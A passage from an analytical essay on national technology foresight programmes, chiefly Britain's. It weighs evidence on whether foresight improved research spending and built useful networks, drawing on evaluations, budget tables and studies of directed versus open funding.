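A forecast that came true is weak evidence that a government should have funded the field, because some developments were easy to predict. The second survey came out in 1977, the year the United States launched its two Voyager probes towards the outer planets. Forecasting that probes would send back data from Uranus required little more than confidence in American engineers, and it gave a Japanese ministry no reason to fund work the United States was already paying for.

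A forecast can also fail in a field that is worth funding. In 1987 and again in 1992, experts expected large solar cells made of amorphous silicon, a form without a regular crystal structure, to turn more than 20 percent of sunlight into electricity. Neither forecast came true by its date. Cells made of crystalline silicon did pass 20 percent and became one of the world's main sources of new electricity. A government would therefore have done better to fund solar research broadly than to fund only the material named in the survey.

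A perfect realisation rate is not desirable. Yokoo points out that topic writers sometimes include rival technologies that cannot all succeed, and goals they know to be ambitious. A committee could raise its rate by leaving these out, but its survey would then be less useful to anyone looking for research to support. The rate also excludes whatever the committee failed to list, and it gives a minor improvement in fishing nets the same weight as the internet.

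Funding the field with more accurate forecasts can be a worse use of public money. Suppose a survey lists ten topics in each of two fields, and the government funds both fields. In the first, nine topics come true, but companies would have achieved eight of them without public money. In the second, only three come true, but none would have happened without it. Public money was therefore needed for one successful topic in the first field and three in the second. If the topics are equally valuable and the two programmes cost the same, the government got more for its money in the second field, even though its realisation rate was 30 percent, compared with 90 percent in the first.

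## Whether research money was better spent

A foresight exercise improved research spending only if research budgets changed, the exercise caused the change, and the new spending achieved more than the old spending would have. Governments have published a good deal of evidence that budgets changed. There is much less evidence that foresight exercises caused the changes, and almost none that the new spending achieved more.

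### Ninety percent aligned

In December 1997 an MP asked the agriculture ministry how foresight had changed its research priorities. Jeff Rooker, one of its ministers, replied that about 90 percent of its research programme aligned with the foresight recommendations, according to Hansard (1997). He named some new work, including joint programmes with industry on horticulture, aquaculture and livestock. But most of the 90 percent can't have been new, because ministries don't replace nine-tenths of their research in two and a half years. There were also more than 360 recommendations, so a programme of research on food and farming was bound to match many of them.

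The research councils had answered in much the same way in July 1995, two months after the steering group reported. *Research councils give Foresight response* (Times Higher Education, 1995) reports that the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council called 14 of the 15 panel reports directly relevant to its work. The Natural Environment Research Council had recently reorganised its programme around six issues, such as pollution and biodiversity, and said all six were relevant to foresight. The councils were also launching or proposing new work, including a £10 million programme in bioinformatics. The health department's reply, in Hansard (1997), was the frankest, describing its research programmes as "sufficiently broad to encompass many of the recommendations".

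Relabelling means describing research in the terms of a new priority without changing the research. This is not necessarily dishonest. A scientist who was studying crop diseases in 1994 may have been doing exactly what a panel recommended a year later, and it would be odd not to count that work under the new priority. But the count is misleading as a measure of what foresight achieved, because it includes work that was under way before the recommendation.

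Suppose a council spends £100 million a year and reports, after an exercise, that £75 million of this matches the new priorities. The £75 million might break down like this:

| Type of spending | £ million |
| --- | --- |
| Grants already running in subjects that became priorities | 55 |
| Other running grants, redescribed so that they count | 10 |
| New grants the council would have made anyway | 7 |
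| New grants the council made because of the exercise | 3 |

The council can truthfully say that most of its budget is aligned with the exercise's priorities, even though the exercise moved only 3 percent of it, or £3 million. Calculating that share requires knowing what the council would have funded without the exercise. The change is an improvement only if the £3 million does more good than it would have done where it was otherwise going to be spent.

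The Office of Science and Technology pointed to the large share of council budgets related to foresight priorities as proof of its influence. POST did not accept this, concluding in its 1997 review that the alignment would "probably have happened anyway" and that foresight's effects on the councils had been "more at the margins". This was an informed judgement, since POST could not observe the budgets the councils would otherwise have set. But the councils' own replies support it, as does a May 1995 editorial in which Times Higher Education said that a significant number of the panels' recommendations were already part of council activity.

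Some people found the small effect reassuring. In 1995 the Royal Society had worried that ministers would press the councils much harder than they pressed other parts of government, distorting the councils' programmes. POST still recorded concern that foresight might be displacing good speculative research.

The government had given everyone a reason to relabel existing projects as foresight work. In Hansard's *Technology foresight programme*, the science minister, Ian Taylor, said his criteria for judging the programme in the short and medium term included the number of people involved, the scale of networking, and the number and value of public research programmes "initiated or enhanced" in response. Times Higher Education reported that a Commons committee thought it reasonable to ask the research councils to show that some of their spending went to foresight priorities, though the committee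 did not want the government to be too directive. After the 1997 election, the new government commissioned an audit of "the level of departmental activity in support of Foresight" (Hansard, 1997). A department could do well on any of these tests by finding existing projects that could be described as foresight.

### Following the money

In April 1996 Taylor gave Parliament a fuller account of the new money (Hansard, 1996). He said that initiatives worth £200 million over four years, from public and private sources together, were already in place. This included £36 million for research equipment in priority areas, £60 million for Foresight Challenge and £70 million for new LINK programmes. That leaves £34 million for the remaining category, new parts of mainstream research programmes, but the two examples he gave, 14 biotechnology programmes and an information society initiative, add up to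 £50 million. Either he counted only part of them or he rounded the total.

By the start of 1997 the total had passed £350 million, though little of it was "new" money, according to Physics World. Stewart argued that at least industry's £62 million was new, because there was no evidence that companies would have provided it without foresight. But there was also no evidence that they wouldn't have, and a company already planning a research project has good reason to apply for a scheme that will pay part of the cost.

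Budget totals are harder to relabel than research projects. If foresight had changed the government's view of which fields mattered most, one might expect the division of money between the six research councils to change too. The table compares the councils' allocations for 1996–97 (Hansard, 1996) and 1998–99 (Hansard, 1998). The last column shows how much more or less each council received in 1998–99 than it would have if its share had stayed the same.

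| Research council | Share in 1996–97 | Share in 1998–99 | Gain or loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineering and Physical Sciences | 30.0% | 29.7% | −£3.3m |
| Medical | 22.5% | 22.5% | +£0.6m |
| Particle Physics and Astronomy | 15.3% | 14.9% | −£5.7m |
| Biotechnology and Biological Sciences | 14.1% | 14.4% | +£4.6m |
| Natural Environment | 13.1% | 13.3% | +£2.6m |
| Economic and Social | 5.0% | 5.1% | +£1.2m |

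About £9 million of the £1,288 million, or 0.7 percent, moved over two years. Particle physics and astronomy lost the most and biotechnology gained the most, which is roughly what a programme devoted to wealth creation might have produced. But the engineering council also lost, even though it had found nearly every panel report relevant to its work. A shift this small could easily have other causes, such as the cost of subscriptions to international laboratories.

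The comparison may miss an early response to foresight, because ministers set the 1996–97 figures in January 1996 and may already have reacted to the panels' reports by then. In February 1995, before the steering group had finished, they had left part of the budget for the following years unallocated so that they could use it for new priorities, including any that came out of foresight (Hansard 1995). This is decent evidence that the government meant to act on the results, whatever they turned out to be. The table also doesn't show money moving within a council, where most of the redirection would have taken place. The biotechnology council's 14 new programmes had £15 million of grants between them, about 9 percent of one year's budget, though the grants presumably ran for several years and some of the work may have been due to start anyway.

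Even a special fund is hard to trace through the accounts. In January 1996 the government planned to spend £10 million of the 1997–98 science budget on Foresight Challenge. The actual allocations, published a year later in Hansard (1997), included nothing under that heading, but the six councils together received about £30 million more than planned. The councils may have taken over the payments, in which case some of the £9 million in the table is Foresight Challenge money.

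The exercise did not have to achieve much to pay for itself. POST put the cost of staff and consultants at more than £6 million and thought participants' unpaid time was probably worth even more. If the total was about £13 million, a 1 percent improvement in the value of a single year's science budget would have covered it. Nobody could have detected an improvement that small, so the lack of visible benefits does not show that the programme wasted money.

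### Evaluations in Germany, Hungary and Sweden

Three other European exercises had formal evaluations. The table gives the findings that concern funding.

| Exercise | Who judged it, and when | Method | Findings on funding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Futur (Germany, 2001–05) | Panel of German and foreign experts, 2003 | A modified form of peer review | Some influence on the research ministry; needed a budget of its own |
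| Technology Foresight Programme (Hungary, 1997–2001) | International panel, 2004 | Interviews and a survey with 62 replies | Weak influence on the direction of public and industrial research |
| Second Technology Foresight (Sweden, 2002–04) | Technopolis, a consultancy, 2005 | Outside evaluation that included interviews with civil servants | Disputed |

The Futur panel was favourable, concluding that the programme had addressed its three aims of opening up policy-making, bringing new people into the discussion of research priorities and producing visions that research programmes could take up. Harper reports that the panel also found evidence of an effect on the ministry and on its programmes and projects. But the panel worked in 2003, when the ministry had only just begun to redirect money towards the visions, so there were no research results to judge. The full evaluation was never published,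 and outsiders have only a short account from 2004 by Cuhls and Georghiou. Harper's own summary of the whole programme is less favourable, saying that its effect was modest and that firms in particular were critical.

In Hungary, the people the panel asked said the most important effects were longer-term thinking and more contact between disciplines. They rated the effects on the programme's original objectives as quite weak, especially its influence on the direction of research. Havas and colleagues say that the government carried out few of the programme's many recommendations. The results later appeared in policies on transport, health, the environment and information technology, sometimes word for word. Copied passages are better evidence of influence than alignment because they show that a civil servant used the report, but they don't show that the policy would have been different without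 it. The panel thought that text sometimes got into policy documents because it was available when someone was drafting them. Harper was a member of this panel, and Georghiou is the first-named author of its report, so a small group of people produced much of the evidence on foresight in Europe.

The Swedish case is more confusing, because two reviews draw opposite conclusions from the same evaluation. Harper lists among the effects "a major shift in national research policy" towards applied research and large concentrations of effort. Havas and colleagues say the evaluators saw little sign of direct influence on political decisions. The foresight report was prepared at the same time as the government's research bill and a national innovation strategy, and it came out too late to influence the bill. Civil servants also thought it read like party politics, and its proposals were too broad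 for any single ministry to carry out.

Both reviews could be right about the facts, and Swedish policy may well have shifted in the direction the foresight report favoured. But the report came too late for the bill, so it is very unlikely to have changed it unless the people writing the bill had heard the ideas earlier. Havas and colleagues therefore give the more convincing account of what the exercise caused.

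Havas and colleagues point out that people who advise ministries often lead foresight exercises too. When a government plan later resembles the foresight report, the same person may have put the idea into both. Havas and colleagues also quote, via Keenan, a verdict on the British programme that "some or all of the successful outcomes" might have come about without it, partly or at a later date. They reply that an idea many people have worked out together is more likely to be carried out than one person's idea. That is probably true, but governments in Hungary and Sweden did not act on most of the ideas that people had worked out together.

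### The Nesta verdict and a later fund

Harper's review for Nesta covered these evaluations and others. She distinguished immediate effects, such as new contacts, from intermediate ones, such as new research programmes, and from ultimate ones, namely better national innovation, stronger competitiveness and better products. She concluded that no evaluation had "conclusively demonstrated" any ultimate effects, but added that this did not rule them out. She did find some support for using foresight to identify priorities.

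Hardly anyone checked whether foresight led to research money being better spent. Most evaluations were light, some were partly self-assessments, and they focused on whether the organisers had run the exercise well. Austria's science ministry assessed its own exercise. The sponsors of Britain's second round wanted to judge it by numerical indicators but settled for a less quantitative approach because they feared that unpaid volunteers would find the measurement intrusive. The four evaluations that Havas and colleagues could use each came within three years of the end of its exercise, and the British one began while the programme was still running. Metcalfe and Georghiou's worked example, however, allowed ten years before anyone used the research.

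Dirk Meissner tried a broader comparison in 2012. He surveyed the managers of national foresight exercises in OECD and European countries, scored each country on eight criteria such as resources, experience and the involvement of outsiders, and compared the scores with an index of national innovation. Countries with higher foresight scores tended to be more innovative. Harper calls the method open to question, and Meissner agreed that it could not show causation. The managers were describing their own work, and, as in Japan's case, a country's wealth may have paid for good foresight instead of resulting from it.

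The most thorough recent British study does not overturn the Nesta verdict. Rosemberg, Brown and Yordanova (2026), in *Final Evaluation of the UKRI Strategic Priorities Fund (SPF)*, assessed an £831 million fund that supported 34 programmes in subjects from modern slavery to space weather. They worked for Technopolis, which had evaluated the Swedish exercise, and over five years gathered more than 750 contributions through interviews, workshops and surveys. The fund raised the same problem of choosing between subjects, though it was not a foresight exercise. The councils and their partners ran the programmes largely as they saw fit, so UKRI steered the fund mainly by choosing which programmes to support.

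For the second wave of the fund, each government department's chief scientific adviser drew up a list of priorities, and the advisers merged the lists at their weekly meetings. They then compared the result with about 80 ideas the councils were developing and found around 50 that fitted. By a second meeting the list was down to 23, with eight marked as top priorities. The Government Office for Science talked to 11 departments and produced a final list of 13 top priorities and five in a second tier. Departments had already published statements of the research they wanted, but the office found that most were not mature enough to use.

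This took far less effort than consulting 10,000 people, and it produced subjects that a department wanted and a council was ready to fund. It also favoured ideas the councils already had, some of which they might have funded another way. The decision not to assign the money to any council or department in advance seems worth copying. Councils told the evaluators that this made them less concerned with securing their own share. ACARD's members, who defended one another's programmes in the early 1980s, had no unassigned money to divide.

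Technopolis' *Strategic Priorities Fund (SPF) evaluation* (2026) avoided the most obvious kind of relabelling by using a computer to classify grant summaries, rather than asking funders which grants matched a priority. Software first sorted 730 of the fund's grants by topic. The evaluators then used keywords from those grants to search 130,246 other UKRI grants, and spot-checked the results by hand. They found nine modern slavery grants from the fund and 32 among the other UKRI grants, so the fund clearly mattered in that small field. In cybersecurity, they found 11 grants from the fund and 805 among the others.

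Classifying grants by keyword can also produce errors. The keywords for research on measuring time included "clock" and "molecular clock". A molecular clock is a method of working out from genetic differences when two species diverged, so some of the 253 other grants that the evaluators counted as timekeeping were probably about evolution. Applicants also write their summaries to suit the funder, so keyword counts still include some relabelled research.

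Rosemberg and colleagues concluded that the fund had increased spending in several priority areas, including productivity, modern slavery, bacterial diseases of plants and mental health. They could not say how much of the money would have reached those areas without the fund, because it was "not possible to measure the counterfactual scenario". A new fund of £831 million will raise spending on whatever it supports, so the finding shows that the fund spent its money where it said it would, but not whether it chose the right subjects.

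The fund's papers scored 1.65 on a field-adjusted measure of citations, compared with 1.34 for British papers in general, and policy documents cited them about 40 percent more than papers from other UKRI grants. The first comparison does not separate the effect of the subject from the quality of the researchers, since teams that win large competitive grants tend to be good already. The second is close to circular, because departments helped to choose the subjects whose results they wanted to use, and their documents would be expected to cite those results.

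Most of the evidence for foresight's effects on funding consists of participants' recollections, and a smaller finding shows why these need checking. Of 19 programme leaders who answered, 58 percent said they had attracted more cross-disciplinary proposals than usual. When the evaluators counted applications that named two or more fields, the share was 46 percent for the fund and 44 percent for the rest of UKRI. The leaders may have meant something subtler than the count could capture, but they seem to have remembered a bigger difference than there was.

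The evaluators found no measured benefits to society that they could attribute to a particular programme, beyond the use of results in policy and practice. They did not expect to find any yet. The last programme closes in 2029–30.

### Directed and open funding compared

Economists have produced stronger evidence on the related question of what happens when a funder specifies the research subject in advance. None of this work involved a foresight exercise.

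In *Opening up Military Innovation*, first circulated in 2021 and since revised, Sabrina Howell, Jason Rathje, John Van Reenen and Jun Wong studied the US Air Force's research awards to small firms. The Air Force had traditionally told firms what it wanted, often in great detail. From 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force might use. First-stage awards were worth about $50,000 in the open competitions and about $150,000 in the conventional ones.

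In both kinds of competition, evaluators scored the proposals and the Air Force funded those above a cut-off. Howell and colleagues compared firms that had narrowly won with firms that had narrowly lost. Such firms are much alike, so any later difference between them is probably due to the award. Winning an open competition made a firm more likely to attract venture capital, to patent, and to see the military adopt its technology. Winning a conventional one had no measurable effect on any of these, though it made the firm more likely to win further conventional awards. Newer firms preferred the open competitions, but Howell and colleagues found evidence that this did not fully explain why the two kinds of competition had different effects.

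This is evidence against narrow specifications, but less clearly against foresight, because a priority such as "materials" or "communications and computing" leaves an applicant nearly as free as an open competition does. The firms were also small and developing products within a few years, while foresight is mainly meant to guide strategic research in universities. The officers who wrote the conventional topics had not consulted thousands of experts, and better-chosen topics might have done better. The study can't rule that out, since it compared ways of inviting proposals, not ways of choosing subjects.

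In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers studied grants that the US National Institutes of Health, which pays for most public medical research in America, sometimes sets aside for a named subject. Myers measured how close each academic scientist's earlier work was to the subject of a call for applications, and estimated how much more money it took to attract those whose work was further away. Even a small change of direction required a substantial increase in the funding a scientist could expect. But the scientists who pursued these grants seemed to be more productive, perhaps by enough to cover the extra cost.

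An invented calculation shows how the two effects combine. Let *c* be the extra cost of getting the same amount of work done in a subject the funder has chosen, and *p* the extra productivity of the people who apply. Directing the money pays if the value of the chosen subject, relative to what the scientists would have done otherwise, is greater than

(1 + *c*) ÷ (1 + *p*)

If *c* is 30 percent and *p* is 20 percent, the chosen subject has to be about 8 percent more valuable. If the call attracts only average scientists, that figure rises to 30 percent. A panel therefore has to pick a field that is better than the one people are in by enough to cover the cost of moving them.

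In Britain's third round of foresight, which began in 2002, a project on uses of the electromagnetic spectrum influenced calls for proposals from the research councils and the Department of Trade and Industry. Havas and colleagues report that the response to those calls fell short of expectations, which suggested that the subject was not ready for commercial use. The panel may have picked the wrong field, or the right one too early. Difficulty in switching fields could also explain the weak response, even if the panel picked well.

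Myers's results suggest that a list of priorities has the most effect when a country already has capable people working in or near the listed fields, which is roughly what the British panels meant by feasibility. The results cannot show whether a foresight exercise would have chosen better subjects than the officials at the National Institutes of Health did.

### A trial of priorities

To settle the matter, a funder would have to separate the effect of directing money from the effect of the foresight exercise. It could do so by dividing a fund into equal portions of, say, £2 million, assigning each portion to a broad area such as health or energy, and then choosing at random how to spend it:

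- an open competition for any proposal in that area;
- a call on a subject that officials choose in their usual way, without seeing the results of the exercise;
- a call on a subject that the exercise has put on its priority list.

The difference between the first two methods would measure the effect of directing money, and the difference between the last two would measure what the exercise adds, which no study has yet measured. Before the exercise begins, officials would also deposit a sealed record of how they intended to divide their main budget. Anyone could then compare this record with the final budget to check whether officials had relabelled existing plans as results of the exercise. A second group of officials, given the same information but not the exercise, could show how much plans change without it.

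The funder would have to decide in advance what counts as success and when to measure it, perhaps after 5, 10 and 15 years. Assessors who did not know how a subject had been chosen would judge the results, including whether anyone outside research had used them. They would also need to record what the scientists who won funding had stopped doing.

The size of the trial depends on how large a difference the funder wants to be able to see. For a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference between two methods, at the usual 5 percent level of significance, each method needs about

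*n* = 15.7 × (*s* ÷ *d*)²

portions, where *d* is the difference in average results and *s* is the standard deviation of results between portions. The table gives the cost of a trial with all three methods.

| Difference to detect | Portions per method | Portions in all | Total at £2m each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 standard deviation | 16 | 48 | £96m |
| Half a standard deviation | 63 | 189 | £378m |
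| One-fifth of a standard deviation | 392 | 1,176 | £2.4bn |

Most of this is money the funder would spend on research anyway. The middle version would use less than 5 percent of the £8.3 billion that UKRI has for government and societal priorities up to 2030. It would still fail to detect a small improvement, which is what the earlier arithmetic about modest tilts would lead one to expect. A few research projects also produce most of the value, so the trial would probably need to be larger than the formula suggests.

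A trial using calls worth £2 million couldn't show what happens when a government doubles the budget of a whole field or builds a telescope. Researchers on different sides of the trial would also read one another's papers, so the two sides wouldn't be fully separate. Ministers would have to leave the arrangement alone for 15 years, and few of the governments that commissioned foresight exercises lasted half as long. Britain's Metascience Unit, which supports research on how to get more out of science funding, could run the trial. The UK Government's *More targeted R&D investment towards driving UK growth and jobs* announced that the unit's funding would treble to £49 million.

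A cheaper study could start with lists that already exist, such as Britain's five critical technologies, Korea's 90 national key technologies and the final priorities for the Strategic Priorities Fund. Researchers could compare the candidates that only just made each list with those that only just missed it, as Howell and colleagues compared firms. They could first check whether the listed technologies received more public money, and later what that money produced. They could also check whether spending on the same technologies rose in countries that had not listed them. Only a few candidates lie close to any one cut-off, so researchers would have to pool the lists of several countries, and officials would have to keep the scores of the technologies they rejected.

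## When the aim became building networks

By the late 1990s, defenders of foresight were saying that it had never mainly been about picking winners. This was partly true of the British programme. The officials who began planning it in 1992 wanted a ranked list of technologies. But when the Royal Society set out the programme's three objectives in October 1995, it put closer contact between scientists, companies and government first, a shared understanding of future markets and technologies second, and guidance on priorities last.

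Georghiou and Keenan say that the 1993 White Paper combined better links between research and industry with advice on public spending, and that networking became prominent after the panels had reported. The timing suited managers, who were publicising the new contacts just as it became clear that 27 broad priorities would not help anyone choose between fields.

Luke Georghiou offered a more flattering explanation in a 1996 article on the British programme, in which he asked in effect why so many business people had worked on it unpaid. He suggested that companies now depended so heavily on outside technology that they could no longer plan entirely in private, and that discussing the future with others helped them anticipate what customers, suppliers and regulators would do. A maker of car parts might learn at a panel meeting that its biggest customer was planning for electric vehicles, which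 would be worth a few days of a director's time even if nobody read the panel's report.

### Wiring up the innovation system

In *Technology foresight for wiring up the national innovation system* (1999), Ben Martin and Ron Johnston compared exercises in Britain, Australia and New Zealand and proposed this benefit as a new reason for governments to fund foresight. A national innovation system consists of the companies, universities, laboratories and public bodies that produce and use new technology, and the links between them. A country can have good laboratories and good companies but gain little from either if they rarely deal with each other. Martin and Johnston argued that foresight could create the missing links and so improve the whole system's ability to learn and innovate.

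Economists usually justify public spending on research by market failure, meaning that companies invest too little because they can't keep all the benefits. Harper explains that the newer argument rests on system failure, meaning that the organisations involved are too poorly connected. To correct a system failure, a government mainly needs to know who should be talking to whom, whereas correcting a market failure requires some idea of which research to support.

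Building networks avoids much of Polanyi's objection, because nobody has to compare oceanography with chemistry. It resembles his picture of helpers solving a jigsaw puzzle in sight of one another. Polanyi thought publications already let scientists follow each other's work. Companies and ministries don't publish most of their plans, so they may have more to gain from meeting.

Georghiou also sorted foresight exercises into generations, each with its own aim and its own test of success. Harper gives a version with five.

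| Generation | Participants | Aim | Test of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Experts | Picking winners | Accurate predictions; results that reach non-experts |
| Second | Academics and industry | Networking the economy | Use of the priorities; new networks between industry and universities |
| Third | Also government and social groups | Wiring up the innovation system | Involvement of these groups; a lasting habit of foresight |
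| Fourth | As in the third, but wider, including regions | A system that organises itself | As in the third, adjusted to what each group expects |
| Fifth | Subject experts, interested groups and foresight specialists | Better research institutions, or help with wider social problems | What foresight adds to other activity in the area |

Meissner (2012) describes the same shift across the first three generations, from accurate predictions to broad networks. Harper says the generations continue to exist side by side, although the word "generation" suggests that each replaced the one before. Japan still runs large expert surveys, and the first British programme had features of at least the first two generations.

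The scheme also makes the early exercises sound more rigorous than they were. Harper notes that evaluators outside Japan have very rarely checked whether predictions were accurate, so most countries dropped accuracy as a test without ever having applied it. None of the tests in the table measures whether research money did more good, although the fifth comes closest.

### From national priorities to single problems

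In June 1997 POST observed that Britain was unusual in concentrating on priorities for research councils and universities, and that some people thought the programme had the wrong target. One option was to use the next round to change attitudes among managers and investors. The organisers were already moving in that direction, and in 1997 and 1998 they tried to reach people in corporate strategy, marketing and finance. They dropped "Technology" from the programme's name partly for that reason.

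The second cycle began on 1 April 1999. Its stated goals were to develop visions of the future and build bridges between business, science and government, in order to increase wealth and improve the quality of life. It had ten panels for sectors of the economy and three for the broader themes of ageing, crime prevention and manufacturing in 2020. The Home Office paid for the crime panel and expected to use the panel's work in its own strategy. Panels no longer had to take part in a Delphi survey. They shared an online library of documents about the future and set up task forces on particular issues, 56 at an early count. Professional bodies could also run their own exercises in partnership with the government.

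Georghiou and Keenan thought at the time that there might be a trade-off between setting priorities and building more and better networks. Organisations such as trade associations and professional institutes exist to promote a point of view, they reasoned, so involving more of them makes it harder to agree on a clear list of priorities. If there is such a trade-off, a government can't add networking to a priority-setting exercise and expect to get both.

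The government ended the second cycle early. Miles, in *UK Foresight*, says it had weaker links to innovation policy than the first, and Harper calls it less successful. This is awkward for the wiring-up argument, because the second cycle was more clearly intended to build networks than any other. Poor organisation may explain the failure, but ministers may also lose interest in a network when it has no decision to inform.

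The third cycle, which started in 2002, concentrated on a few projects, most of which each addressed a single policy problem. One looked at flooding over the next 30 to 100 years and another at obesity over the next 40. Others covered infectious diseases, addiction, transport and online crime. A department responsible for the problem could take over the results. Miles reports that similar work spread across government under names such as "horizon scanning", but that critics complained it was poorly coordinated and failed to support overall priorities for science and technology. By then, Britain's main foresight programme was mostly advising ministers on particular problems.

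### Evidence that the networks worked

POST's 1997 review, which drew on the opinions of people involved and on exercises abroad, reported "a wide consensus" that networking had been "a real success". It said barriers had fallen between academics and industrialists, between disciplines and between companies, although many remained. The Royal Society had also called networking "a real success" in 1995 and listed the same three kinds of contact in very similar words. Its evidence was that every panel report had emphasised networking, so much of the consensus may come from panel members' descriptions of their own work.

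Georghiou and Keenan, who carried out the fullest evaluation of the first cycle "on a shoestring budget", agreed that everyone valued the networking. They also found that barriers had appeared between panel members and outsiders, and between the panels themselves. The financial services panel had very senior members, but when it began promoting its recommendations, it found that few people in the industry had heard of foresight. Small firms were especially hard to reach.

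The applications to the Foresight Challenge are better evidence because they record what people did. More than 500 groups prepared joint proposals in the first round. But some of the partners must have known each other already, and the prospect of a grant gave the others a good reason to meet.

The new contacts also gave scientists a stronger case for money. The Labour government reviewed all public spending in its first 18 months and gave science a substantial increase. Georghiou and Keenan thought scientists had been helped by being able to say they had already set priorities and to describe future opportunities for industry. They called this possibly one of the programme's most important outcomes, though hard to attribute to it. If they were right, foresight affected the size of the science budget more than its division between fields.

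In 2006 a team from PREST, the Manchester institute that had helped design the original programme, evaluated the third cycle. It used evidence from project teams and the people they worked with to trace a chain of effects from immediate contacts to later influence on policy. Harper quotes the evaluation's conclusions that the programme had "directly informed national policies" and that every project had brought together a varied group of able specialists. Some senior policy-makers had worked with scientists for the first time.

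Miles (2006), in *Foresight*, lists the evaluators as Hugh Cameron, Luke Georghiou, Michael Keenan, Ozcan Saritas and himself. They knew the subject well, but several had spent years developing and promoting the practice they were judging. Assembling a varied group is also an easy test for an organiser to pass, since it mostly requires inviting the right people. The finding about national policy is more informative because an organiser can't produce that result alone.

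Two years later the Foresight unit commissioned a review from the London School of Economics. *The impact and value of the Foresight research programme* (Dunleavy, Bastow and Tinkler, 2008) examined eight projects and ranked them by overall impact. The reviewers interviewed 50 people, ran an online survey of professionals and users of the research, and asked independent academics to assess the flooding report. They also searched the web, the press and research council sites for references to each project, which let them check what participants said.

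| Impact | Projects |
| --- | --- |
| Major in most sectors | Obesity; flooding |
| Major but inconsistent | Infectious diseases; brain science and addiction |
| Moderate in some sectors | Cognitive systems; transport infrastructure; online trust and crime |
| Low or uncertain | Electromagnetic spectrum |

Almost all survey respondents, who were mostly scientists, engineers and medical researchers, agreed that bringing together people from different backgrounds was a major strength. Only about half agreed that the "Foresight model works well", and about one in ten disagreed. Some contacts led to further work. After the project on infectious diseases, government laboratories for plant and animal health collaborated on a handheld device for diagnosing disease in the field. The National Flood Forum, which represents communities at risk, worked with insurers on incentives for householders to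 prepare for floods.

Other contacts didn't last. Many academics told Dunleavy and colleagues that they had lost touch as a small group came to dominate their project. Some specialists who built models had never met the scientists who were supposed to use them. One interviewee said of the brain science project that "there was a fanfare and then it went flat". A researcher on the transport project claimed that the Department for Transport had used its scenarios in business planning, but the reviewers found nobody there who could confirm it.

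The two most influential projects may have owed their influence more to timing than to networking. Both finished shortly before the government published a major strategy on the same subject. Civil servants said that the flooding report partly influenced the Treasury's decision to raise spending on flood risk to £800 million a year. This is an impressive result, but it seems to have come from giving good scientific advice to a department that wanted it. The electromagnetic spectrum project was the least influential, although Harper says it was the only one designed to find opportunities for innovation and so was the closest to the original purpose of foresight.

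### Japanese participants on policy influence

Yoda's *Perceptions of Domain Experts on Impact of Foresight on Policy-Making* reports the views of experts who contributed to five Japanese foresight exercises between 1996 and 2007. These were the sixth, seventh and eighth Delphi surveys and two panel studies for Innovation 25, the government's long-term strategy. Yoda interviewed a few panel members for about an hour each in 2008, then sent a web questionnaire to panel members, survey respondents and workshop participants, and received 561 replies.

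Respondents generally did not think the exercises had a very strong effect on policy. Of those who took part in the sixth survey, more than 40 percent called the effect weak or moderately weak, 45 percent chose the middle answer and 11 percent called it strong or moderately strong. Across the exercises, almost 80 percent thought the influence was too small. Between 50 and 60 percent blamed a lack of government effort, and a similar share blamed a lack of public interest. Fewer than 5 percent blamed the method. One panel member told Yoda that Japan had a system for authorising such reports but none for using them.

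Respondents also rated the effect on particular areas of policy from 1 (weak) to 5 (strong). Cooperation between companies, universities and government was rated relatively high, as was research funding, but both scored only around 3. This gives the networking argument slight support at best.

Researchers may not know what happens inside a ministry, and some were recalling events from more than ten years earlier. Response rates were also low. Yoda tested whether ignorance explained the poor ratings by comparing people who had followed the results with those who hadn't. Panel members who had followed them most closely rated the influence at 3.14 on average, still only near the middle of the scale, against 2.07 for people who had not been on a panel and paid no attention afterwards. Yoda worked for the institute that ran the Delphi surveys, so he had no obvious reason to make them look ineffective.

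### Learning from experience or lowering the bar

Practitioners can fairly say they learned what foresight does well. As early as 1984, Irvine and Martin had put the process above the forecasts in their five Cs. The Royal Society judged the first British Delphi survey "largely worthless" but found the workshops valuable for ideas and contacts. The organisers dropped the compulsory survey from the next cycle, and later stopped covering the whole economy and studied problems that a department was responsible for. In *Emerging Technologies and Opportunities for International Science and Technology Foresight*, Van Zwanenberg, Ely and Stirling describe a similar shift in many countries, from exercises run by experts to ones that admit a wider range of assumptions and aims.

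But the newer claim, that foresight builds networks, is also much harder to disprove. An organiser decides whom to invite, and an evaluator then asks those people whether meeting was useful. Senior people who gave up their weekends to attend are unlikely to say it was a waste of time. Georghiou and Keenan, in *Evaluation of national foresight activities* (2006), concluded that no single method of evaluation suits every exercise and that foresight cannot be fully evaluated apart from its context. That is true of most public policies, but it makes it easy for evaluators to choose the test after seeing the results.

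I would not treat these as equally good descriptions of every cycle.

The change of aim looks most like learning in the third cycle, whose organisers stated their aims and produced some traceable results. It looks more like an excuse when people use it to defend the first cycle, which the government had announced partly as a guide to public spending. No proof emerged that the money was better spent, and building good networks doesn't show that it was.

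The claim about networks could be tested. The first British programme had a pool of about 10,000 experts, of whom close to 300 sat on panels. Researchers could have compared panel members with the rest of the pool, counting each group's joint grants and publications with people from other sectors in the five years before and after the panels met. Panel members were probably better connected to begin with, so a fairer test would invite people at random from a list of suitable candidates. *Developing the capacity to assess the impact of foresight* offers practitioners a scheme for designing and assessing exercises, based partly on its author's experience of more than 100 projects. The scheme may well help them run better exercises, but measuring the effect on networks requires a comparison with people who did not take part. In 2017, 18 years after the wiring-up article, Andersen and colleagues,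 including Johnston himself, introduced new research on the effects of foresight by noting that knowledge of them was still "markedly limited".

Building networks may also depend on the aim of informing policy, which it was supposed to replace. Yoda suggests that experts will take part more readily, and put in more effort, if they believe their work matters for policy. He did not test this, but one of his interviewees was "very discouraged" because the government ignored the results. An exercise openly run only for networking might therefore attract fewer of the experts whom others would want to meet.

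### Cheaper ways to build networks

Foresight is only one of many ways for researchers and companies to meet, as Yoda points out, so its value depends on how much it adds to the others. A rough comparison needs two figures for each method:

cost per lasting contact = cost per participant ÷ share of participants who gain a lasting contact

If the first British cycle cost about £13 million, including volunteers' time, and involved 10,000 people, it cost about £1,300 per participant. If a one-day workshop costs £300 per person and 5 percent of those who attend gain a lasting contact, each contact costs £6,000. For the foresight exercise to match that, about 22 percent of its participants would have to gain one, which seems a lot when many of them only filled in a questionnaire. The comparison is a little unfair, because the £13 million also paid for reports and priorities, and a contact between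 a company chairman and a chief scientist may be worth more than most. But anyone who defends the exercise mainly for its networks has to treat most of the £13 million as the cost of building them.

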